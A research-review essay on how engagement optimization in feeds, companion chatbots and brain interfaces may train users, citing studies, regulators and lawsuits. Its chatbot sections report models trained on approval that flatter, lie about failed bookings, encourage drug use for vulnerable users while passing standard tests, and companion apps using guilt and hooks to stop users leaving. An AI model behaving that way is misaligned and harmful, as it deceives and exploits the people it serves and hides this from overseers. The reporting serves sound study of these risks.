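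The 31% is the best available estimate of how far use departs from considered preferences, but it doesn't measure how much of the gap an operator caused. Some of the gap may exist however a feed is designed, just as people would eat more crisps than they intend to whichever crisps they bought. People would choose the other 69% of use even with perfect self-control.

Studies disagree on whether taking a break from social media improves well-being. In 2018, Allcott, Gentzkow and two colleagues paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. This freed about an hour a day and raised well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, a small improvement. Weeks after the deactivation ended, these users were still using Facebook about 23% less than the comparison group. But in 2025, Laura Lemahieu and colleagues pooled ten experiments on social media breaks and found no significant effect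 on mood or life satisfaction.

### Whether the circuitry itself changes

Studies of brain structure disagree. Wadsley and Ihssen describe one in which an app recorded 62 people's Facebook use for five weeks, and heavier users had a smaller nucleus accumbens. Most of the other structural studies didn't find this. Two studies linked addiction scores to the volume of the anterior cingulate cortex, a region involved in self-control. People with higher scores had a smaller volume in one study and a larger volume in the other, although the studies measured different parts of the region. A study of 88 smartphone users found that those with problematic use had a smaller orbitofrontal cortex, which helps evaluate rewards. PsyPost reports on later research that found a larger one in people with more signs of short-video addiction, and the researchers interpreted the extra volume as greater sensitivity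 to reward. If both a larger and a smaller region can count as a sign of addiction, researchers can't yet infer much about addiction from a region's size.

Even a consistent difference wouldn't show that apps caused it, since people with certain brains may be drawn to certain apps. Following people over time helps. One team scanned 189 young people once a year for three years and found faster thinning of part of the prefrontal cortex in heavy users, but the result disappeared after a correction for the number of regions tested. Maria Maza and colleagues followed 169 American adolescents for three years. In those who said they checked social media most often, the brain's response to expected social feedback grew, while in the others it shrank. Frequent checking may have made them more sensitive to feedback, or adolescents who were becoming more sensitive may have checked more.

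In the closest thing to an experiment that Wadsley and Ihssen found, researchers asked 19 light users, all men, to spend two hours a day on social media for four weeks. Afterward, the pattern of connections between their brain regions looked more like that of 30 heavy users. However, the study had no comparison group of light users who carried on as before, so part of the change could have come from the passage of time or from being scanned a second time. It is also unclear whether the change would have lasted. Wadsley and Ihssen consider it premature to call problematic social media use a disease like drug addiction.

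Unlike ordinary MRI, positron emission tomography can measure dopamine, using a small dose of a radioactive tracer, but the cost and radiation keep studies small. Andrew Westbrook and colleagues used it to scan 22 people and compared the results with logs from their phones. People who devoted a larger share of their phone use to social apps had a lower capacity to make dopamine in part of the striatum. In 2011, researchers in South Korea found fewer available dopamine receptors in five men with internet addiction than in seven other men. Neither study followed people over time, so neither can show whether phone or internet use caused the differences.

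Jack Miller and colleagues, however, found no meaningful link between screen time and the organization of brain activity in data on nearly 12,000 American children aged 9 to 12. Screen time includes much besides feeds, so the study could have missed an effect specific to feeds, but a large effect of screen time in general is unlikely.

### Disputes over the word "addiction"

Neither of the two main manuals for diagnosing mental disorders recognizes an addiction to short videos. Li and colleagues found evidence for most of the usual symptoms of addiction, including withdrawal and relapse, but little sign of tolerance, the need for increasing doses. In surveys, most teenage TikTok users watch for a fairly stable three hours or so a day. The researchers therefore prefer the term "problematic use."

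Others think questionnaires create much of the problem. In 2020, Liam Satchell and colleagues rewrote a social media addiction scale to ask about spending time with friends offline. By its standards, 69% of their 807 respondents were addicted to their friends. In 2025, Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood reported that 18% of a sample of American Instagram users thought they were at least somewhat addicted, but only about 2% had symptoms that suggested a risk of addiction. Prompting users to think of their use as an addiction also made them feel less in control of it.

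Anderson and Wood think that most of what people call addiction is habit. If they are right, these habits are still evidence that apps train their users. A user with a strong habit and no disorder may open an app 40 times a day because doing so was rewarded in the past.

### Regulators, juries and company documents

On February 6, 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's design breaches the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the Commission thinks constantly rewarding users with new content can push them into "autopilot mode." TikTok called the findings "categorically false."

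A similar finding against Meta followed on July 10. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) cites infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalized recommendations. It also says that Meta's time-management tools are easy to dismiss and don't meaningfully reduce use. On November 6, the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* added the "rabbit hole" effect, in which interacting with videos about sadness or body image brings more of them. All three findings are preliminary, so the companies can still contest them. A final decision against Meta could bring a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) considers the legal basis for the finding against Meta contestable.

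In the United States, juries have made the decisions. Section 230, a federal law, largely protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so plaintiffs have focused on design. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in harming a woman, now 20, who said she became addicted as a child. ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reports that the jury awarded her $3 million and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. A day before that verdict, a New Mexico jury set a penalty of $375 million against Meta for harming children's mental health and safety. Meta, which maintains that teen mental health "cannot be linked to a single app," has appealed the Los Angeles verdict and said it would appeal the New Mexico one. YouTube also planned to appeal.

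The next Los Angeles test case, with two teenage plaintiffs, never reached a verdict because TikTok, YouTube, Meta and finally Snap settled on confidential terms (Bansal, 2026, *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?*). One critic of Snap told Bansal that the company feared what its internal documents would reveal.

Some documents from other companies are already public. In October 2024, NPR reported on improperly redacted TikTok files from Kentucky's lawsuit. TikTok had worked out that a user forms a habit after about 260 videos. It had also tested a tool that prompted teenagers to stop after an hour, which cut their average use from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107. TikTok said the complaint quoted its documents misleadingly. In November 2025, Reuters described a court filing about a 2020 Meta study in which people who gave up Facebook for a week reported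 less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta stopped the research and later said the study's method was flawed.

Lawyers choose such documents to win cases, and a week of self-reports from people who know they have given something up isn't strong evidence of harm. The TikTok figure is more telling because a company has to measure a habit to count the videos it takes to form one. An operator that measures habits can select designs for their effect on those habits, which is the third condition for training.

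The Commission wants Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default. That would remove two ways of keeping people on the app, but the recommender would still learn from the same metric and might learn others. The Commission has also said that Meta should make its recommender "less engagement-oriented," which would change the system's objective.

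## Companion apps and chatbots tuned to user approval

A chatbot writes something new for each user, while a feed mostly rearranges other people's posts. If a chatbot's operator rewards replies that users like or that keep them talking, training can change the chatbot's tone, its opinions and even how it reacts when someone wants to leave. Companion apps, which offer friendship, romance or emotional support, have the most obvious reason to train chatbots this way. General-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT also learn partly from their users' approval.

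### Turning conversations into rewards

Chai Research, which runs the companion app Chai, was early to publish its method, in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023). The researchers wanted to avoid paying people to rank thousands of replies, so they used users' behavior in the app as a sign of interest. In one version, a reply counted as good if the user wrote back and bad if the conversation ended. In another, a reply counted as bad if the user pressed a button to get a different one.

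A reward model learned to predict these labels. Each time a user wrote something, the chatbot drafted four replies, and the app sent the one that the reward model scored highest. Chai tried three reward models on separate groups of new users for 30 days and compared them with the same chatbot without a reward model:

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users returning on day 30 |
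|---|---|---|
| The user will write back | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user won't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These percentages are relative. If 10% of users would otherwise have come back on day 30, a 30.3% improvement means about 13% did.

The first reward model lengthened conversations the most but did the least to bring people back. Similarly, *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) reports that the people who had the longest sessions with Zo, an older Microsoft chatbot, tended to have fewer of them. That is only a correlation, but together with Chai's experiment it suggests that an operator has to decide whether it wants longer sessions or more return visits. An operator that hopes to build a habit would do better to reward return visits.

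Chai's users probably found the replies better, since they asked for a different one about 8% less often under all three reward models. Star ratings were less useful to the company because 84% of them were already the top score. A reward model that predicted top ratings had no clear effect on conversation length.

### Hearts and thumbs

Meta has trained a chatbot using "Love" reactions, the heart emojis that users of its Meta AI assistant can add to a reply by holding a finger on it. Users add them to about one message in a thousand. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, built a reward model that predicted these reactions and combined it with two others, one for helpfulness and one for safety. They kept the weight for helpfulness at 0.7 and for safety at 0.3, and set the weight for Love reactions to 0, 0.1 or 0.3.

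In a live test, the middle version got 9.7% more hearts than the version that ignored hearts, and the strongest version got 28% more. The strongest version's tone also became noticeably bubblier. Both versions scored lower on helpfulness and safety, although the middle one lost little helpfulness. The reward model also tended to give justified refusals lower scores, because few users send a heart after a chatbot refuses their request.

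Users often leave a heart as they end a conversation. When the researchers pushed the training too far, the chatbot learned to end conversations, repeating lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" The researchers had chosen hearts as the training signal partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week. But happy users may both give more hearts and come back, so getting extra hearts with cheerful goodbyes may not make anyone more likely to return.

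### The update that OpenAI withdrew

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it on April 28.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. It called this an early assessment and didn't isolate the effect of the ratings, so the case doesn't show how much damage they would have done alone.

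The failure of OpenAI's pre-release checks is better documented. The standard evaluations looked good, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said it felt slightly off, but the company had no launch test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. It sided with the users and released the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call." The A/B test couldn't have exposed the problem, because it measured the same kind of approval that training had rewarded.

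*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction." OpenAI also promised to let concerns about a model's behavior block a launch even when A/B tests look good.

Meta has since published the most detailed recent account of how an operator tunes social chatbots. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The stated goal was to increase engagement. The main reward came from trained annotators, who compared two replies and picked the more engaging one. The team found users' own signals too noisy to serve as the main reward, so it used predictions of whether a user would give a thumbs-up or write back within ten minutes only for selecting training examples.

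Meta moved away from rewarding users' reactions directly, but it still optimized for engagement. Seven of the eight versions it released publicly increased engagement in week-long tests, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. The models also got better at following instructions, and violations of a character's description fell from 26.6% to 5.8%, which users presumably welcomed. A one-week test can't show whether people's habits changed.

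### Manipulation learned from simulated users

Training chatbots on user approval can produce behavior worse than flattery. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with a small, safety-trained version of Meta's Llama model. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the model to give more replies like the approved ones and fewer like the rejected ones, and they repeated this until approval stopped rising.

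They tested four situations:

- **Therapy:** A user wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and approves of encouragement.
- **Booking:** The chatbot tries to book a trip, but the booking tool fails. The user can't see the error and dislikes hearing about it.
- **Advice:** A user is unsure whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking, and will rate the chatbot more highly after a good experience.
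- **Politics:** A user's question gives away an opinion, and the user likes agreement.

Within a few rounds, the chatbot was encouraging drug use and violence in the therapy conversations. It also claimed that failed bookings had gone through, left out the drawbacks of smoking and agreed with extreme political views.

This result is partly due to the design, because the researchers had created users who rewarded bad behavior. So they reran the therapy test with such users making up only 2% of the total, while the other 98% rewarded sound advice. The chatbot learned to use background details about each user to tell the two groups apart, even when no detail explicitly described the user as gullible. It gave good advice to the majority and harmful encouragement to the vulnerable minority.

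Some invented numbers show why so small a group is enough. Suppose ordinary users approve of honest advice 70% of the time and of harmful encouragement 30% of the time, while vulnerable users approve of honest advice 30% of the time and encouragement 90% of the time. With 2% vulnerable users, the average approval is

honest with everyone: 0.98 × 0.7 + 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.692

encouraging with everyone: 0.98 × 0.3 + 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.312

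honest with most, encouraging with the vulnerable: 0.98 × 0.7 + 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.704

Targeting vulnerable users raises a chatbot's approval by barely one percentage point, but this strategy still scores highest. As long as the chatbot can recognize these users, it can behave well toward everyone else without lowering its approval.

The researchers tried two main fixes. They first mixed ordinary safety examples into the training, up to 75% of the data, which did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting. They then had another model veto harmful conversations before the chatbot could learn from them. This often helped, but no version they tried worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, the veto stopped the chatbot from lying about failed bookings, but the chatbot learned to talk people out of their trips instead, which is harder to catch.

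Standard tests also missed much of the problem. The manipulative chatbots often scored no worse than the original model on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, and when 2% of users were vulnerable, there was no difference in scores. Adding safety examples improved the scores even where it didn't reduce the harm. When the researchers had a trained model write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

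All of this happened in conversations of only one or two turns, without the long planning horizons that create an incentive for a recommender to change its users' tastes. When the researchers tried up to ten turns, training became unstable and the harm didn't clearly increase. The experiment shows how training for approval can change a chatbot, but it couldn't test how that chatbot then changes people, because the simulated users had no lasting preferences to shift.

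Williams and colleagues got similar results with Google's Gemma 2 models, including one more than three times as large. No outside group seems to have repeated the experiment directly. The closest evidence from real people is a 2024 study by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, which found that training on human feedback could make a model better at convincing people that its wrong answers were right. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) reports a related problem in models that compete for an audience.

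Real users also sometimes approve of conversations that could harm them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations that could distort a person's beliefs, values or actions than to conversations in general.

### Hidden aims that people don't notice

The 233-person trial by Sabour and colleagues suggests that people often don't notice manipulation and mark it down, which makes their ratings a weaker protection. The researchers told some of the AI agents to covertly steer people toward a particular bad option, such as a product they didn't need or a habit of blaming themselves.

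These agents worked, but the paper is inconsistent about how well. In its results section, financial decisions shifted harmfully in 61.4% of cases with these agents and 28.3% with a neutral agent. The gap is smaller in its abstract.

Yet 86.4% of people who discussed emotional decisions with a manipulative agent found it helpful, compared with 87.1% for the neutral agent. Only 8.1% mentioned any sign of a hidden motive. People discussing financial decisions were somewhat more suspicious, but 86.8% still found the manipulative agent helpful. Agents given both a hidden goal and a list of proven psychological tactics didn't lead more people to harmful choices than agents given only the hidden goal.

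The decisions were hypothetical, and the agents manipulated people on the researchers' instructions. Still, an operator training its chatbot on these participants' opinions would have had little reason to remove the manipulation, especially from the emotional conversations.

### How companion apps respond to goodbyes

People often say goodbye to a chatbot instead of just closing the app. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, found farewells in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations in three collections of chats, and in more than half of some of the longest ones. An app can therefore detect when someone is about to leave and try to prevent it.

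To test whether companion apps try to keep users from leaving, researchers had GPT-4o play a user on six popular ones. It exchanged four messages with a companion and then said goodbye, 200 times per app. On five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of replies to the goodbye used guilt, pressure or a hook to keep the user talking. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, gave no such replies.

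The audit doesn't show where these replies came from. An operator may have trained its chatbot for retention, or the chatbot may have learned to be clingy from romantic fiction. Chai had the lowest rate of such replies among the five, even though it had published its work on retention, so optimizing for retention doesn't always produce clingy goodbyes.

The researchers then tested the tactics on people. In one experiment, 1,161 American adults chatted with a companion for 15 minutes and said goodbye, after which they could leave or keep talking. In another, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and said how likely they would be to stop using such an app, on a scale from 0 to 100:

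| The companion's reply to the goodbye | Seconds people stayed | Messages they sent | Intention to quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A neutral farewell | 16 | 0.23 | 46 |
| "I want to say one more thing" | 98 | 3.60 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 | 1.59 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 | 1.46 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 0.98 | 48 |
| Begs the user not to leave | 42 | 0.93 | 70 |

People stayed for reasons other than enjoyment. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the "one more thing" hook raised curiosity by 15 points or more but had no effect on enjoyment, whether the earlier chat had lasted five minutes or fifteen. When the replies were more forceful, some people stayed to complain and many stayed to be polite. Among 250 people who kept talking after a manipulative reply, three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave.

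The last column suggests which tactics an operator would keep after A/B testing. Begging and grabbing keep people briefly but may drive them away for good, so a company that measured retention might drop them. The hook kept people longest and didn't make them any more inclined to quit. Meta's chatbot learned to say goodbye too often because it was rewarded for hearts, which users tend to send at the end of a conversation. A chatbot rewarded for extra minutes might learn the hook instead.

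These experiments measured a single delay of a minute or two. They show that a companion can exploit curiosity and good manners, but they don't show that anyone became more attached to it.

### Four weeks with a warmer chatbot

The best evidence on attachment comes from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), which reports an experiment at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. The researchers tried to vary how much a chatbot behaved as if it wanted a relationship while changing as little else as possible.

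A language model represents text as long lists of numbers. The researchers found a pattern, called a steering vector, that made Llama 3.1 more relationship-seeking when added to those numbers. The model became warmer and more humorous, claimed feelings and experiences, and took a personal interest in the user. Subtracting the pattern made it cold and formal. They used strengths of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. In simulations, users who asked the model to change its manner could easily override a written instruction to be warm, but not a strong steering vector.

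The main trial enrolled 2,028 adults, chosen to be representative of the UK population, and about 400 people used each version of the chatbot. Participants talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned half of them to discuss emotional and personal topics and half to discuss British policy debates. They also varied whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations, which made little difference. Another 1,506 people had one session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later.

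After the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking chatbots 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the 20th, the gap had narrowed to 4 points, as ratings fell by 0.17 points per session for the relationship-seeking chatbots and rose by 0.19 for the cold ones. People found both types about equally helpful throughout.

Attachment, by contrast, increased. Each week, participants rated how sad they were that their conversations had finished. This separation distress averaged 6 points higher with the warm versions. It rose in every group, more steeply with warmer versions, although most of the increase came in the last week, when people were about to lose access. At the end of the month, people who had used the warm versions also scored 5.8 points higher on their intention to seek AI companionship in future, after adjusting for their earlier intentions.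 A single conversation had no detectable effect of this kind a month later.

Kirk and colleagues treated ratings of how likable and engaging the chatbot was as a measure of liking, and separation distress as a measure of wanting. They then estimated whether each rose or fell over the month for each person:

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| **Liking rose** | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| **Liking fell** | 23.0% | 18.1% |

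The 23.0% whose wanting rose while their liking fell match, in a much milder form, the pattern that Berridge and Robinson describe in addiction. That figure covers everyone in the trial, including people who used the cold versions. Using a warm version instead of a cold one raised the share of people who showed this pattern by roughly four percentage points, or about one extra person in every 23. The difference was one in 11 between people who discussed emotional topics with a warm chatbot and people who discussed politics with a cold one.

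The warm versions put people in a slightly better mood right after a conversation, but this benefit faded over the month. They made no measurable difference to emotional health (depression, anxiety and general well-being) or to loneliness and social connection. The estimates were precise enough to rule out all but very small effects.

Engagement, attachment and demand for future companionship all peaked at a warmth strength of 0.5 and were lower at 1. The researchers also scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that newer models were more relationship-seeking. The typical 2025 model corresponded to a strength of about 0.3, not far below the peak. An operator that tuned its model only to users' first impressions would probably end up near the peak too.

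The experiment relied almost entirely on self-reports and included no brain measurements, so "wanting" here means a feeling people described. Sadness at parting isn't quite the same as a drive to seek something out. A better measure would be how often people opened the chatbot when they weren't being paid, but the trial fixed the schedule. The closest thing to a behavioral test came at the end, when people could spend extra unpaid time saying goodbye to their chatbot. Overall, 44% did, but the rate was not significantly higher for the warm versions than for the cold ones.

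The four groups in the table also reflect only the direction of each trend, so a slight fall in liking counts as much as a large one. The steering vector changed sycophancy as well as warmth. As its strength increased from −1.5 to 1.5, the model's score on a sycophancy test rose from 36.9% to 88.6%, so some of the attachment may have been a response to flattery.

The researchers set the chatbot's warmth themselves. They didn't train it on engagement, and it had no objective that people's attachment could serve. The trial therefore shows that a few weeks of warm conversation can change what people say they want. That change would count as training if an operator had selected the warm personality because it brought people back. The trial ended with the last conversations, so it is unknown whether the attachment lasted.

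### What people gain from companions

Many people use chatbots for company and find it worthwhile. A third of the participants in the main trial had used AI for companionship or emotional support in the previous year, mostly through general-purpose assistants. De Freitas, who led the study of farewells, found in earlier experiments that AI companions reduce loneliness, largely because people feel heard.

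This doesn't contradict the British trial. Kirk and colleagues compared warm chatbots with cold ones, so they could have missed a benefit that both provide. They also studied the general public, and lonely people have more to gain. When they compared a month of emotional conversations with a single session, they found no difference in emotional health, but these were separate studies and they hadn't randomly assigned people between them. The relief may also be brief, like the improvement in mood after each conversation.

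Some of the benefits may be serious. In a 2024 survey of about 1,000 students who used Replika, Bethanie Maples and colleagues found that 3% credited it with stopping their suicidal thoughts. The survey had no comparison group, but even a small chance of such an effect matters. In 2025, Michael Heinz and colleagues reported a randomized trial of a chatbot built for mental health treatment. Symptoms of depression and anxiety fell more among people who used it than among people on a waiting list. Its designers had trained it to treat people, not to keep them engaged.

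Users' accounts are mixed. *Frictionless Love* (Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) draws on 248,830 posts from seven Reddit communities, from which the researchers extracted 8,207 descriptions of interactions with AI companions. They found 11,245 mentions of benefits and 10,852 of harms, and 73% of the interactions involved some form of support. Romantic companions were often associated with managing moods and with strong attachment. Disruption to people's lives came up more often with companions that acted as coaches or guardians, so the risk isn't confined to romance. People who post about their companions are probably more involved with them than most users are, and the researchers inferred signs of addiction from the text without examining anyone.

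### What delayed ratings would change

Operators usually collect ratings during or just after a single conversation, which is when the warm chatbots in the British trial had their largest advantage. An operator choosing between a warm model and a cooler, more accurate one might consider the extra accuracy worth 6 points of engagingness. It would then choose the warm model based on ratings from the first session, when that model leads by 11 points, but the cooler one based on ratings from the 20th session, when the lead is only 4.

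Judged on engagingness alone, the warm versions were still slightly ahead after four weeks, so waiting that long wouldn't have reversed the result. The gap had been closing by about 0.36 points a session. At that rate it would have disappeared after about 11 more sessions, but ratings of the warm versions may well have stopped falling before then.

An operator that replaced first-day ratings with 30-day retention would be looking further ahead, but it would be measuring whether people came back, not whether they were glad they had. In the trial, attachment grew as enjoyment faded, so a retention target could favor warm chatbots even more than first-day ratings do. OpenAI's promise to give more weight to long-term satisfaction could therefore help or backfire, depending on how the company measures it.

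Delaying the request for a rating helps most when users find out in the meantime how things went. A traveler who gives a thumbs-up to a booking that was never made will change her mind at the airport. The evidence in *Who's in Charge?* fits this. Users rated potentially harmful conversations highly, but their ratings were well below average when there were signs that they had already acted on a distorted judgment, and in these cases they often expressed regret. Ratings stayed above average, however, when users had come to believe something false. Someone who still holds a false belief has no reason to complain about the chatbot that encouraged it, however late the operator asks.

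Delayed ratings are also slow to collect and hard to learn from. As Irvine and colleagues point out, a test of 30-day retention takes at least 30 days, and each user has to stay with the same chatbot throughout. After a month, it is nearly impossible to tell which of several hundred replies made a user stay. Han and colleagues found that long-term signals such as retention can be much harder to predict than hearts.

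An operator could avoid much of this difficulty by using delayed ratings to choose between finished models rather than to score individual replies. It could randomly assign each new user one of two models and ask everyone a month later whether the time had been well spent. It would have to include people who had quit, or the results would come only from those who liked the chatbot or couldn't stop using it. It could also ask some users to go without the chatbot for a week before answering, so that they weren't judging it in the middle of a conversation they didn't want to end.

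## What a brain interface would add: reading and writing reward signals

Feeds and chatbots have to infer what people find rewarding from their behavior, such as clicking, replying or coming back the next day. A brain interface could read what a person is trying to do, such as move a hand or say a word. It could also read more direct signs of how rewarding the person finds something, or write to the brain by changing activity in the circuits that learn from reward.

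Most of the promised speedup from merging with AI would come from reading people's intentions, which would let them give a machine instructions faster. Reading reward signals would give the machine feedback to learn from, and writing them would let it change what the person learns. These two abilities matter more than speed in determining whether the person trains the machine or the machine trains the person, but they are much further from everyday use than reading intentions.

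### What implants do now

Nearly all the experimental implants that connect people to computers read intentions. In January 2024, Noland Arbaugh, who is paralyzed from the neck down, became the first person with a Neuralink implant. As Vance describes, its electrodes sit in his motor cortex, and he moves a cursor by thinking about where he wants it to go. In November 2026, Neuralink announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved its first pivotal trial of the implant, which is still experimental. A pivotal trial is a late-stage trial that can support an application to sell a device. Silverman reports in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that more than 30 people had taken part in Neuralink's studies by then.

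Other implants decode speech. *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (Constantin, 2026) describes a man who used one independently for two years and works full time. In September 2026, Paradromics announced that its first participant had used the company's implant to talk to her grandchildren on the phone in her own words.

These devices mainly learn from their users which patterns of brain activity go with which movements or sounds. They may also learn a little about reward. In 2015, Brandi Marsh, Joseph Francis and colleagues found that neurons in the motor cortex of monkeys fired differently when the animals expected a reward.

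Doctors have been writing signals to the brain for decades. More than 100,000 people have had deep brain stimulators, mostly to control the symptoms of Parkinson's disease. The stimulators usually target circuits for movement, but some patients have become impulsive after treatment.

### What companies plan

Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* lists studies of device control and speech, and a planned one for people with severe vision loss. Restoring sight would mean writing to the visual cortex, not to reward circuitry. Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026) describes a patent the company received on November 17, 2026, for an interface made of living neurons. Neurons grown outside the body would sit on the surface of the cortex and grow into the brain. The device would read them with a camera or electrodes and write to them with light. Companies patent many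 things they never build, so the patent is weak evidence about Neuralink's products.

Merge Labs, which Sam Altman co-founded, wants to reach far more of the brain with less surgery. Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take* reports that the company has raised $252 million and is starting with ultrasound, combined with proteins that would make neural activity easier to detect. Mikhail Shapiro, another co-founder, said that ultrasound could also change brain activity. The company's launch text, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Sam Altman raises $252 million for brain computer interface venture*, mentions both transmitting and receiving information. Merge Labs plans to begin with patients, and its founders expect the work to take many years. Getting the proteins into neurons would presumably require gene therapy, and no existing gene therapy spreads widely enough through the brain.

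In *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026), OpenAI expects brain interfaces to rely on AI that can "interpret intent, adapt to individuals" and cope with noisy signals. To adapt to an individual, an AI needs some feedback on whether it did well. OpenAI doesn't specify what feedback it would use, which could be anything from a spoken correction to activity in the brain's reward circuitry.

Nudge, a startup co-founded by Fred Ehrsam of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, is more open about wanting to change how people feel. Nudge's *Our Mission, Technology, and Approach* (2025) sets out a plan to treat addiction, chronic pain and anxiety with ultrasound, and later to sell a device, as easy to use as headphones, meant to improve mood, focus and memory. Its first device is a helmet that works inside an MRI scanner. By July 2025 the company had raised $100 million and was using the helmet on research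 participants nearly every day, according to Nudge's *Building Whole Brain Interfaces for Everyday Life* (2025). In Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Billionaire Hires Neuralink Employees for Brain Startup* (2025), scientists said they still had many questions about the plan and the science behind it.

Subsense hopes to stimulate and read neurons with nanoparticles controlled by magnetic coils in a cap. Fortune's *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* (2026) reports that the company is still experimenting on mice.

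### Forecasting attention from brain activity

The best evidence that brain activity can reveal what will hold people's attention comes from Brian Knutson's group at Stanford. In 2020, Lester Tong, Knutson and colleagues scanned people while they watched YouTube videos and decided whether to keep watching. Videos tended to get more views on YouTube and hold viewers longer if their opening moments produced more activity in the nucleus accumbens and less in the anterior insula, a region that often responds to unpleasant or risky things. The scans improved the forecast over one based only on the participants' choices and ratings.

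*Neuroforecasting reveals generalizable components of choice* (Genevsky, Tong and Knutson, 2025) tested the forecast on a new audience. It compared the choices and brain activity of 40 scanned people with the choices of 992 internet users who were offered the same videos. The scanned group's choices explained only 0.5% of the variation in the videos' popularity among the internet users, while the group's brain activity explained 21.6%. In a similar test with crowdfunding projects, the figures were 9.9% and 25.2%. An earlier paper, *When Brain Beats Behavior* (Genevsky, Yoon and Knutson, 2017), used scans of 30 people to forecast which projects would get funded weeks later.

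The forecasts also worked for internet users who differed from the scanned group in age, income and other characteristics. For the least similar quarter of the video audience, brain activity explained 22.6% of the variation, compared with 3.6% for choices. Scanning about 20 to 25 people was enough to make the forecasts. But there were only about 30 videos, and even the best model of their popularity explained less than 30% of the variation.

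It may seem odd that people's brains forecast the crowd better than their choices do. Genevsky and colleagues explain it by dividing the value of an option into two parts:

value to one person = part shared with most people + part particular to that person

In their account, accumbens activity mostly reflects the shared part. It was more similar across the people scanned than activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, where people seem to weigh a choice against their own memories and circumstances. Activity in both regions predicted a person's own choices, but only accumbens activity predicted the crowd's.

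This helps marketers more than it helps someone who wants an AI to serve her in particular. Suppose a car chase has a shared value of 0.8 but a particular value of −0.5 to a woman who dislikes noise, for a total of 0.3. A video about grafting apple trees has a shared value of 0.2 and a particular value to her of 0.6, for a total of 0.8. An AI that could read only the shared part would show her the car chase. A real accumbens signal would contain some of both, since it also predicts individual choices, but an AI trained on it would probably still favor videos that tempt most people.

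With the right objective, the signal could help her. Her reading app might detect that she keeps opening celebrity news out of habit, with little response in her accumbens, and offer her something else. An operator that wanted viewing time could instead generate twenty openings for the same video and keep the one that produced the strongest response. Because the signal appears as a video begins, it reflects anticipation, which is closer to wanting than to liking, so the app could become very good at making openings that draw her in without making videos she likes more.

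The operator could do this without putting a device on its customers, by scanning 25 volunteers and showing the winning opening to millions of people. Reading reward continuously from each user is much harder, because an MRI scanner weighs several tons. Ultrasound might eventually replace MRI, since it can also track the blood flow that follows neural activity. In June 2026, Aleph's *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026) presented a detailed image of the blood vessels in a living person's brain, made through the intact skull, though such an image is still far from a reading of what the person wants. *‘The pieces are finally in place’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Bridge Neurotech raised $13.5 million in October for a similar goal.

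### Brain self-stimulation

In 1954, James Olds and Peter Milner of McGill University reported that rats would press a lever to send a brief electrical pulse into their own brains. With the electrode in certain places, especially the septal area near the front of the brain, rats pressed hundreds of times an hour. They soon stopped when the researchers switched off the current. Rats in later experiments pressed thousands of times an hour. In 1965, Aryeh Routtenberg and Janet Lindy gave rats one hour a day to press for food or stimulation, and some chose stimulation until they starved.

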